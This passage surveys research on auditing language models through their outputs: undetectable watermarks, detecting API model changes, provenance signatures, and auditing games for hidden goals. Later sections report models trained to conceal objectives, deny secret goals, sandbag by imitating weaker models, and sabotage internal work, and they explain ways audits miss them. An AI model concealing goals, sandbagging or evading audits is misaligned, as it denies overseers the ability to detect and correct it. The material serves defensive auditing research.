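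This gives the program the same access as the auditor with the on/off switch. If a watermark is undetectable, no efficient method that works without the key can identify it, including Wang and colleagues' method.

The main tool is a pseudorandom function, a formula $F_k$ that turns any input into a number. Anyone with the key $k$ can calculate the number easily, but without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the numbers for different inputs from independent random draws.

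To choose between "grey" and "overcast", an ordinary program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if $u$ is below 0.5. The watermarked program calculates $u = F_k(x)$ instead, where $x$ includes the text so far. As long as the inputs never repeat, an outsider sees "overcast" half the time and finds no pattern in when it appears.

Someone who holds the key can recalculate $u$ at each position and predict every such choice. An unrelated text would match 20 predictions in a row about once in a million times, so a single text can convince the key's holder that the watermark is present. An outsider limited to efficient algorithms learns nothing useful even from a million texts.

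The proof works by contradiction. If a program could distinguish watermarked answers from ordinary ones, someone could use it to distinguish $F_k$ from real randomness, which should be impossible. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) uses this kind of argument to prove that its watermark is undetectable.

The same input always gives the same number, so repeated inputs are the weak point. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir solved this problem with a watermark that *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes as the first undetectable one with any provable robustness to changes in the text. Their program starts each answer with ordinary random draws. Once the opening is so improbable that it will almost certainly never recur, the program uses it as an input to the pseudorandom function and begins the watermark.

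The more answers an outsider might collect, the more improbable each opening must be. If there were only about a million equally likely openings ($2^{20}$), an outsider could expect one repeat within roughly 1,450 answers. With $2^{80}$ equally likely openings, the chance of any repeat among a million answers is less than one in a trillion.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Enough entropy.** Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable the text is. If a prompt has only one acceptable answer, a program can't add a watermark without changing that answer. Zhao and colleagues note that undetectable text watermarks can work only on sufficiently random text.
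- **A secret key.** The watermarked text looks ordinary only to people who don't have the key. If the key leaks, anyone can detect the watermark.
- **Limited computing power.** With unlimited computing power, an outsider could try every key. About 200 choices like the one between "grey" and "overcast" would be enough to identify a 128-bit key, but trying all the keys at a trillion per second would take about $10^{19}$ years.

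As with the noisy parity problem, the obstacle in the last case is computing time. Even a short text contains enough information to identify the key. Wang and Shang's own undetectable watermark relies on a version of the noisy parity problem being hard. No one has proved that such problems are hard or that pseudorandom functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on both.

An auditor with a large sample of answers can detect a hidden rule that distorts their distribution, even if each answer looks normal by itself. But the auditor can miss a rule whose effects look random without the key, such as an undetectable watermark or a backdoor that uses similar cryptography. Finding no pattern in a million answers is therefore evidence against many simple watermarks, but not against a well-made undetectable one.

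Undetectable watermarks were not practical for language models when Wang and Shang reviewed them in 2025. The main problem with Christ, Gunn and Zamir's design, according to Gloaguen and colleagues, is that it generates text slowly. Gloaguen and colleagues tried a simpler compromise that applies a watermark only when the preceding few tokens are improbable enough. Raising that threshold weakened both the key holder's detector and the outsider's test, but the outsider's test weakened faster.

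## Telling which model answered and whether it has changed

Every model has its own distribution of answers, which can be used to identify it even if the provider hasn't added a watermark. A customer can check whether an API runs the model it advertises, or whether the model has changed since last month. A developer can check whether a competitor has built a product on the developer's model. The evidence ranges from a few hundred sampled answers to a single complete set of logprobs.

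### Comparing answers from two sources

Many companies sell access to open-weight models that they run on their own machines. They can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, but this slightly changes what the model writes. A customer can look for such changes with Model Equality Testing, a two-sample test by Gao and colleagues that compares text from the company's API with text generated using the published weights.

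The test measures the distance between the two sources by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two answers are. If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference model, and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the API to the same prompt, then

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and $k$ is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the API 60%. Two reference answers then match 68% of the time, two API answers match 52% of the time, and a reference answer and an API answer match 56% of the time, so the distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the API also answered "yes" 80% of the time, all three match rates would be 68% and the distance would be zero.

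For longer answers, the kernel is the number of matching token positions, as described earlier. To set the threshold for flagging a change, Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference model and recorded how much the two samples in each pair differed by chance. Shuffling the two samples being compared together instead requires fewer reference answers but can make the test somewhat less likely to detect a real change.

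The median power of 77.4% reported earlier was for 50-token continuations of Wikipedia extracts. The test also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia text. A substituted model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the power was 100% for every pair except some within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

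In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited nine companies' endpoints for four Llama models, 31 endpoints in all. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version. They flagged eleven: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

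Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its sample answers were noticeably less varied. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization, which may have been too slight to detect. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

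### Using the reference model's rankings

A customer who can run the reference model can look up how highly it ranks each token in the API's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a rank-based uniformity test that uses these rankings, which Zhu and colleagues built in 2025. For each prompt, the customer collects one answer from the API and typically 100 from the reference model, scores them all by the reference model's token rankings, and notes where the API's answer places among the rest. If both sources run the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to place anywhere from first to last. If the API's answers place near one end too often, the models differ. Since the test needs only one API answer per prompt, the customer can spread the queries over many prompts.

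These tests accept any text that the reference model could plausibly have written. Karvonen and colleagues developed a stricter check for providers willing to share their random seed. Many programs choose a token by adding random numbers to the logits and taking the highest total. With the seed, a checker can repeat this calculation and measure how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. On honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. A customer without the seed can still use it by requesting answers at temperature zero, where the random numbers have no effect.

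### Watching prompts that are nearly tied

Collecting hundreds of answers is affordable for one audit but expensive for a customer who wants to check every hour. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cut the cost by choosing prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable, which they call border inputs.

If the two tokens' logits differ by $\Delta$, and all other tokens are unlikely, the first token's probability at temperature $T$ is

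$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

Suppose the two tokens are tied, and an update raises the first one's logit by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its probability moves from 50% to 50.5%, a change that would take tens of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves from 50% to 88%. But if the first token's logit already leads by 1, a low temperature hides the update, because at 0.01 that token is chosen practically every time both before and after.

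The top two logits should almost never tie exactly, but computers round them, and small variations between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one first token. They found at least one border input for about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. Border inputs for one model tended to work when another company served the same model, but not for different models.

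Their method, B3IT, uses five border inputs, prompts on which the model is evenly split between two tokens. It collects 50 answers to each at the start, then three to each whenever the customer wants to check for a change. An update usually breaks the tie, so the same token appears every time. Three draws from an even split also agree a quarter of the time by chance, so one prompt is weak evidence. If the five prompts were independent, the three answers would match on every prompt by chance in only about one check in 1,000. B3IT averages the shift in answers over the prompts.

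The researchers tested B3IT on TinyChange, a benchmark made by altering open models by controlled amounts. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90. A temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

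B3IT then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. The other seven lack such direct confirmation.

The method requires access to the first token the model writes. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Customers also can't use it as designed on models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose interface has no temperature setting.

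### Averaging logprobs

Logprobs make close monitoring cheaper still. The 2025 method of Chauvin and colleagues, called logprob tracking, sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the logprobs of the top candidates. Because logprobs fluctuate between identical requests, the method averages each token's logprob over several replies. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the averages for token $i$ before and after a possible change, and $m$ tokens appeared in all, the test statistic is

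$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

When a token is missing from one reply's top candidates, the method assigns it the lowest logprob in that reply. It then shuffles the replies between the two periods to find out how large $S$ would be by chance.

A prompt as uninformative as "x" works because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which changes its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts raised the AUC by only about one percentage point. The next table compares the methods on the first version of TinyChange, which has 58 variants of each of five models. The costs are for collecting one response to each prompt every hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

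| Method | What it uses | AUC | Cost per year (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | 332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.670 | 146 |

Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation, at about a thousandth of the cost of Model Equality Testing. It also reliably detected pruning, which sets some weights to zero, when only one weight in 1,024 was removed. Model Equality Testing detected pruning reliably only when about half the weights were removed.

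All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices instead of every weight. After one step on a small Qwen model, LoRA had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They flagged a change only when $S$ was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer, and two replied that they could not share details, so nobody outside the providers knows how many of the suspected changes were real.

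A provider could defeat the method by recognising the monitoring queries and answering them from the old model. Withholding logprobs is simpler.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company might fine-tune someone else's open-weight model and sell access to it under a new name. The tests above would show only that the two models differ, but the original model's developer needs evidence that the new model was derived from the original.

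Similar output is poor evidence that one model descends from another. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-1.4B, an open model, with a sibling that its developers had trained separately on nearly the same data. On an existing measure of similarity, the sibling scored 0.80, while a fine-tuned descendant of Pythia-1.4B scored 0.77. A test based on this measure would have classified the siblings as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

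Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use the order in which the original model saw its training examples. Models remember recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of this survive fine-tuning. The test takes a sample of training examples, obtains the suspect model's logprob for each, and computes the Spearman correlation between the logprobs and the training order. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.)

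Developers usually shuffle their training data at random. Any correlation between that order and an independently trained model is due to chance, even if the model learned from the same documents, so the p-value is exact.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. By chance, a correlation over $n$ examples varies around zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore one standard error with 10,000 examples, which could easily be chance, but ten standard errors with a million. Some texts are also easier to predict than others, whatever their place in the order. Subtracting an independent model's logprobs removes much of this variation and cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

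The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models from the Pythia and OLMo families and got p-values of around $10^{-8}$ or lower in all but six cases. In three of those six, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. The public model pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, matched the training order of a different version of the dataset, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

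The test can also work without logprobs. The developer gives the suspect model the start of a training example, samples the next token $N$ times, and uses the share of samples that match the real next token as an estimate of that token's probability. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on OLMo-7B with three million prefixes of 16 tokens.

| Samples per prefix | Rank correlation between estimated and true logprobs | p-value of the descent test |
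|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 4 | 0.85 | $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 16 | 0.92 | $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |

One sample per prefix shows only whether the token matched, but that was enough across three million prefixes. The estimation errors are unrelated to the training order, so they weaken the test without causing false positives. Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 16 improved the estimates but did not lower the p-value.

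Sometimes the developer has only a collection of text, such as a social media account's posts, and can't query the model that produced it. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with successive parts of the training data, and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another repeats the last part of the original model's training several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the original model finds the text more likely than the retrained copies do. This version can work with a few hundred tokens, though the researchers ran it mainly on very small models.

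All versions of the test require the training order, which most developers keep secret. The original developer can run the test privately, but would have to disclose at least part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia pages, to convince anyone else.

### The ellipse signature

With full logprobs, one output can be enough to identify a model. The softmax bottleneck confines each model's logits to a flat space of its own. But an outsider can recover that space through the interface, as the 2024 attacks did, and then invent logits that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a second constraint that is much harder to imitate.

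The normalization step just before the output layer usually rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The output layer then stretches and rotates the sphere, so the logits lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. (Models often rescale and shift the individual entries after normalizing, which changes the ellipse's shape and position but leaves it an ellipse.)

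In the earlier example with four tokens, a hidden state $(a, b)$ gives the logits $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. If the model also normalizes the hidden state so that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, every output satisfies

$$(z_3 - z_1)^2 + (z_3 - z_2)^2 = 1.$$

The hidden state (0.6, 0.8), for example, gives the logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.2), and $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The logits (1, 1, 2, 0) lie in the right flat space, but $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so this model can't have produced them. The check uses only differences between logits, which logprobs also provide.

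Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from four open models, first adjusting each output to fit the flat space of the model under test. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The check could also distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from a slightly earlier one. The checker needs the parameters of the output layer and the last normalization step, but not the prompt or the rest of the model.

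All known methods of imitating the signature start with reconstructing the ellipse. Its equation has about $d^2/2$ unknown coefficients, where $d$ is the hidden dimension, so an outsider needs about that many outputs. Each output takes on the order of $d$ logprobs, which the interface returns a few at a time. The prompts also have to get slightly longer as $d$ grows, because there aren't enough short ones. The total cost grows like $d^3 \log d$. The paper's cost estimates use OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

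| Model | Hidden dimension | Outputs needed | Cost of queries (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | 1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (estimated upper limit) | 10.8 million | 150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | 16.5 million |

Fitting the ellipse to these outputs is the greater obstacle. It requires solving for about $d^2$ unknowns, which takes time proportional to $d^6$ with the usual methods, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the time by 64. The researchers extrapolate from fits in up to 256 dimensions and estimate that fitting the ellipse for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors. They have not ruled out a faster method, and a running time of $d^6$ gives far less protection than cryptographers usually require.

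They suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether the model had produced a harmful answer. But the signature covers only one token position at a time, so someone could collect genuine logprobs from many different answers and splice them into an answer the model never gave. The disputed answer would also need to come with its logprobs, which most providers no longer return in full.

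### The ranking signature

A ranking of tokens by probability can also identify a model, even without the probabilities. In the four-token example, the model can produce only 8 of the 24 possible rankings (ignoring ties), whatever its hidden state. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example with seven tokens and a hidden state of three numbers. A random output layer of this size can produce 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings, or 7%.

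The share of rankings that a model can produce shrinks quickly as models grow. With $v$ tokens, there are $v!$ possible rankings, but a model can produce at most about $v^{2d}$ of them. A full ranking from one real model's output layer is therefore extremely unlikely to be possible for another's. Someone with the weights can check a ranking by using linear programming to look for a hidden state that would produce it. If leaked weights can't produce the rankings that an API returns, they aren't the API's weights.

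Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from Pythia-70M and checked whether altered copies could produce them. One training update changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, yet the updated output layer couldn't produce any of the 100 rankings. The signature can therefore confirm that two output layers are identical, but unlike the training-order test, it can't connect a fine-tuned model to its parent.

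They also proved that constructing an output layer to fit a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for someone who has the complete set. The proof covers only the worst case, and nobody knows how hard typical cases are. In a small trial with 128 tokens and 64 dimensions, ordinary optimization matched 48 rankings in three of five attempts and usually failed beyond 50. The three successful copies matched none of 2,000 new rankings from the original.

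An outsider who can't copy the signature can still learn a lot about the output layer from full rankings. If two tokens tend to rise and fall together in the rankings, their logits are probably correlated, and the pattern of correlations reflects the rows of $W$. The singular value decomposition used on logits then reveals the hidden dimension and an approximate output layer. The proof assumes that hidden states follow a bell-shaped distribution and that every token's logit varies equally, which is only roughly true of real models. The attack worked fairly well on Pythia-70M, but its best approximation of the output layer could reproduce almost none of the model's full rankings.

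A provider can limit the leak by returning only the top $k$ tokens. For Pythia-70M, values of $k$ between about 370 and 16,000 were enough to distinguish the model from a sibling trained on similar data, but the recovered output layer was a less accurate estimate of the real one than the sibling's output layer was. Finlayson and colleagues suggest setting $k$ equal to the hidden dimension, which also worked on the larger Olmo 3 8B. These limits apply to the attack they tried, and a better attack might need fewer tokens.

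Commercial interfaces that list 20 tokens show far too few for this signature. In one test, it took 2,481 tokens to tell Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version. If an interface lets users ban tokens, they can recover more of the ranking, one token at a time, by repeatedly banning the top token and resending the request.

### What a detected difference means

An alarm from any of the change tests shows that the outputs differ, but the cause could be quantization, new hardware, an edited system prompt or further training. One of the 37 changes that logprob tracking flagged was probably a cosmetic change to the tokenizer, since only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same. B3IT raised the same kind of alarm when one Mistral model replaced another.

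Hardware differences particularly interfere with sensitive tests. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same Qwen model without tampering on two types of graphics processor, and the results differed enough to make a real change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 hard to detect. An auditor who accepts all hardware variation as normal to avoid false alarms may therefore miss small changes to the model.

The size of the difference is also a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on coding problems, the MMD between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. It could be an even poorer guide to safety. A few altered weights might add a backdoor, while a different processor might shift every logprob without changing the model's behavior. Learning what a model was fine-tuned to do takes further comparison with the original.

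An auditor who already knows which behaviour matters can use a narrower test that ignores harmless differences. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) score each answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and compare the old and new models' scores. The auditor chooses how much change to tolerate, and the test measures the evidence that the change exceeds that limit.

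The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on how the two models' scores will differ in the next batch, using a small neural network trained on the scores so far to choose each bet. If the change is within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20 is at most 5%. The auditor raises the alarm if the total reaches 20 dollars. The 5% limit covers the whole series, so the auditor can check after every batch without pushing the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

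Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and saved ten versions during the process. With the tolerance at zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. But a toxicity score would not reveal that a model had started to recommend one supplier's products in polite language.

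## Questioning a model widely to find a concealed goal

An auditor who suspects that a model has a concealed goal may not know what to measure, because the goal could be almost anything, such as favouring a supplier, making users emotionally dependent or putting bugs into code. A toxicity test works because the auditor has already decided to measure toxicity. Someone recovering an output layer knows in advance that the answer is a matrix, and can check it by predicting new logits. No calculation turns a model's answers into a description of a concealed goal, so the auditor has to guess the goal and test the guess.

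A model's output layer stays the same whatever anyone asks, but the model may react to being questioned, and its answers about itself can be false. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tasks with a secret objective in the system prompt. In one, the model tutored a user while trying to get the user's email address. They instructed the model to keep the objective confidential, and when they later asked whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one. Repeating that question would only have measured more precisely how often the model denied having one.

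### How an audit proceeds

The auditor first collects answers to widely varied prompts, writing as people with different jobs, opinions and motives, in both single messages and long conversations. Anything odd becomes a hypothesis to test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instructed an automated auditor to keep several hypotheses open, change one thing at a time, and report the narrowest trigger that the evidence supports.

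One test model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. If an auditor notices it gushing over a proposal whose author mentioned working at Anthropic, the auditor can resend the proposal in four versions that place the author at Anthropic, at another AI company, at a hospital, or at no named employer. If only the Anthropic version gets uncritical praise, the trigger is probably Anthropic, rather than AI research or employment in general.

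An effect this large takes few answers to detect, so the hard part is thinking to mention Anthropic in the questions. If the model omits all criticism in 90% of its answers to Anthropic staff and 40% of its answers to others, 20 answers of each kind will usually reveal the difference. The one-point tilt in product recommendations took about 19,600.

The auditor then needs to test each hypothesis on new prompts, not on the answers that suggested it, because thousands of answers will contain some patterns by chance. An auditor who checks 200 false hypotheses at the 5% significance level should expect about ten to pass. The auditor also repeats the comparison on a reference model without the goal, ideally the same model before the suspect training. If that model is also kinder to Anthropic staff, the habit came from something other than the goal.

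### From human teams to automated auditors

Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

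People who have learned a model's concealed goal can't repeat the audit, so researchers began using AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

AuditBench provides 56 such models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only when a particular subject comes up. For example, some models slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others invent citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

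The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4.

At this stage, Sheshadri and colleagues report, the document-trained models confessed to their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the transcript-trained models in response to about 9%. To reduce these rates, the researchers used an automated questioner to draw out confessions and another model to rewrite them without the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught some models to imitate the rewritten answers. A second method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, the confession rates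 fell to about 2% and 1%, respectively. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

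| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus basic text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat plus automated prefilling | 51.6% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "my real goal is to", and the model continues from there. None of these techniques helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself. In the automated versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the answers.

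User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, worked especially well on the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The model often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could identify what to test. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, but with automated user sampling it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one (both with SFT against confession).

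These success rates overstate what an outside auditor could achieve. The agent knew that a hidden behaviour existed and had ten guesses, and the rates don't measure how often it would wrongly report one in a normal model. Most commercial interfaces also offer little more than ordinary chat, while the three techniques need more control over the text that reaches the model.

### Why the implanting method matters

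Across all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models with KTO. With automated text completion, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. On the transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

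A document-trained model was trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour. Asking it to continue a plain document matches the format of that training, so it tends to write more such descriptions. A transcript-trained model learned only from examples of the behaviour, which don't describe it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) suggests that transcript-trained models lack "introspective access" to their behaviour, meaning, loosely, that they are not aware of it.

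A model that doesn't confess may therefore be concealing its behaviour or may be unable to describe it. Prasanna and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in the document-trained models, using a tool that translates activations into sentences. When they started the model's answer with a partial confession, the tool named the hidden behaviour in 32–41% of cases for SFT models but 5–6% for KTO models. They think KTO removed much of the models' awareness of the behaviour, though they can't rule out that it taught the models to conceal it better.

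An auditor can still see what such a model does. When asked to improve a sentence about a restaurant's prices, one KTO model with a hidden concern for animal welfare did so, then urged the user to look into the restaurant's ingredient sourcing. Prasanna and colleagues found that the KTO models showed their behaviours on everyday prompts more often than the SFT models did, and sometimes incoherently.

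### Why evidence went unused

A tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent never used basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents with this basic version succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed.

Other tools distracted the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor whose standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage. These agents questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. They identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using ordinary chat, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60. Their overall success rate was 30.9%.

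The agents also misread evidence. Thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than recognising it. Petri's summaries of one model described enthusiasm that grew during the conversation, which was the hidden behaviour, but agents took it for sycophancy.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested its pre-release audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three Claude models to sabotage the company's internal work and prepared two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the averages obscured these warnings because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in minor ways. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring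 transcripts correctly classified all five models within two hours.

Averages are suited to detecting a small bias that affects every answer, but a goal that produces only a few incriminating answers shows up in the most extreme ones. The researchers had not trained these saboteur models to hide their goals, so the result is weak evidence about models that do hide them.

### Comparison with tools that read activations

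Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent five tools that read or change a model's activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with SFT, and they lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points on KTO models.

One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and ordinary chat revealed this in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features with readable labels, showed features related to AI governance and raised the number of successful runs to 8. Automated prefilling and automated text completion each succeeded in 15 runs without using activations. The worst tool added a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, which was meant to make the model more honest. It cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because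 the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

Activations were more useful in a game where one team deliberately made its models' outputs uninformative. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), this team trained models to sandbag, or hide their abilities by doing badly on tests. The investigating team spent up to 160 person-hours on five models and classified only one correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three benign models. The first team had given the benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

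The sandbaggers had learned to imitate the outputs of a weaker model. The better the imitation, the less an auditor can learn from outputs, however many there are. Probes on the activations correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also raised false alarms about the odd habits, so the investigators found the results hard to trust.

### Follow-up questions as measurements

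An auditor can also use a model's answers about itself without believing them. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let a model answer a question and then asked about 50 fixed follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" For each follow-up question $q_j$, they recorded

$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j),$$

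where $x$ is the original question and $a$ is the model's answer. A linear classifier, like the probes described earlier, then makes its prediction from a weighted sum of these probabilities and a few other measures of confidence.

The classifier's weights come from labelled examples. Suppose a normal model has an 80% chance of outputting the claim that its responses are free from bias, and a sabotaged one has a 65% chance. The classifier can use that gap even if both models are biased.

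The researchers used system prompts to tell copies of two OpenAI models to answer questions wrongly or hide bugs in code, and tried to distinguish these copies from normal ones.

| Task and model | Follow-up questions | One question about confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 75% |
| Yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o mini | 93% | 61% |
| Code, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 65% |
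| Code, GPT-4o mini | 100% | 53% |

The same approach could distinguish models of different sizes and predict whether an individual answer was correct. It also works on an interface without logprobs if the auditor estimates each probability by repeated sampling. In a test of predicting whether GPT-3.5's answers were correct, sampling lowered AUC by less than 2 points. But with 20 samples for each of 50 questions, the auditor needs 1,000 short replies for every answer they want to examine.

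The need for labelled examples limits the method more than the cost does. To train the classifier, the auditor must already have answers from a model with the fault and from one without it. There is no reason to expect a classifier trained to recognise deliberately wrong answers to recognise a hidden loyalty to a supplier. The method can check many models for a known fault, but it can't identify an unknown one. The faults in these tests also came from system prompts, and faults from training might affect the answers differently.

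### When a normal model confesses

Another problem is that a model with no hidden goal may invent one when pressed to reveal it. Prasanna and colleagues gave the original Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that forbade it to deny having a goal, then asked it 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" It often replied that its goal was to maximise user engagement.

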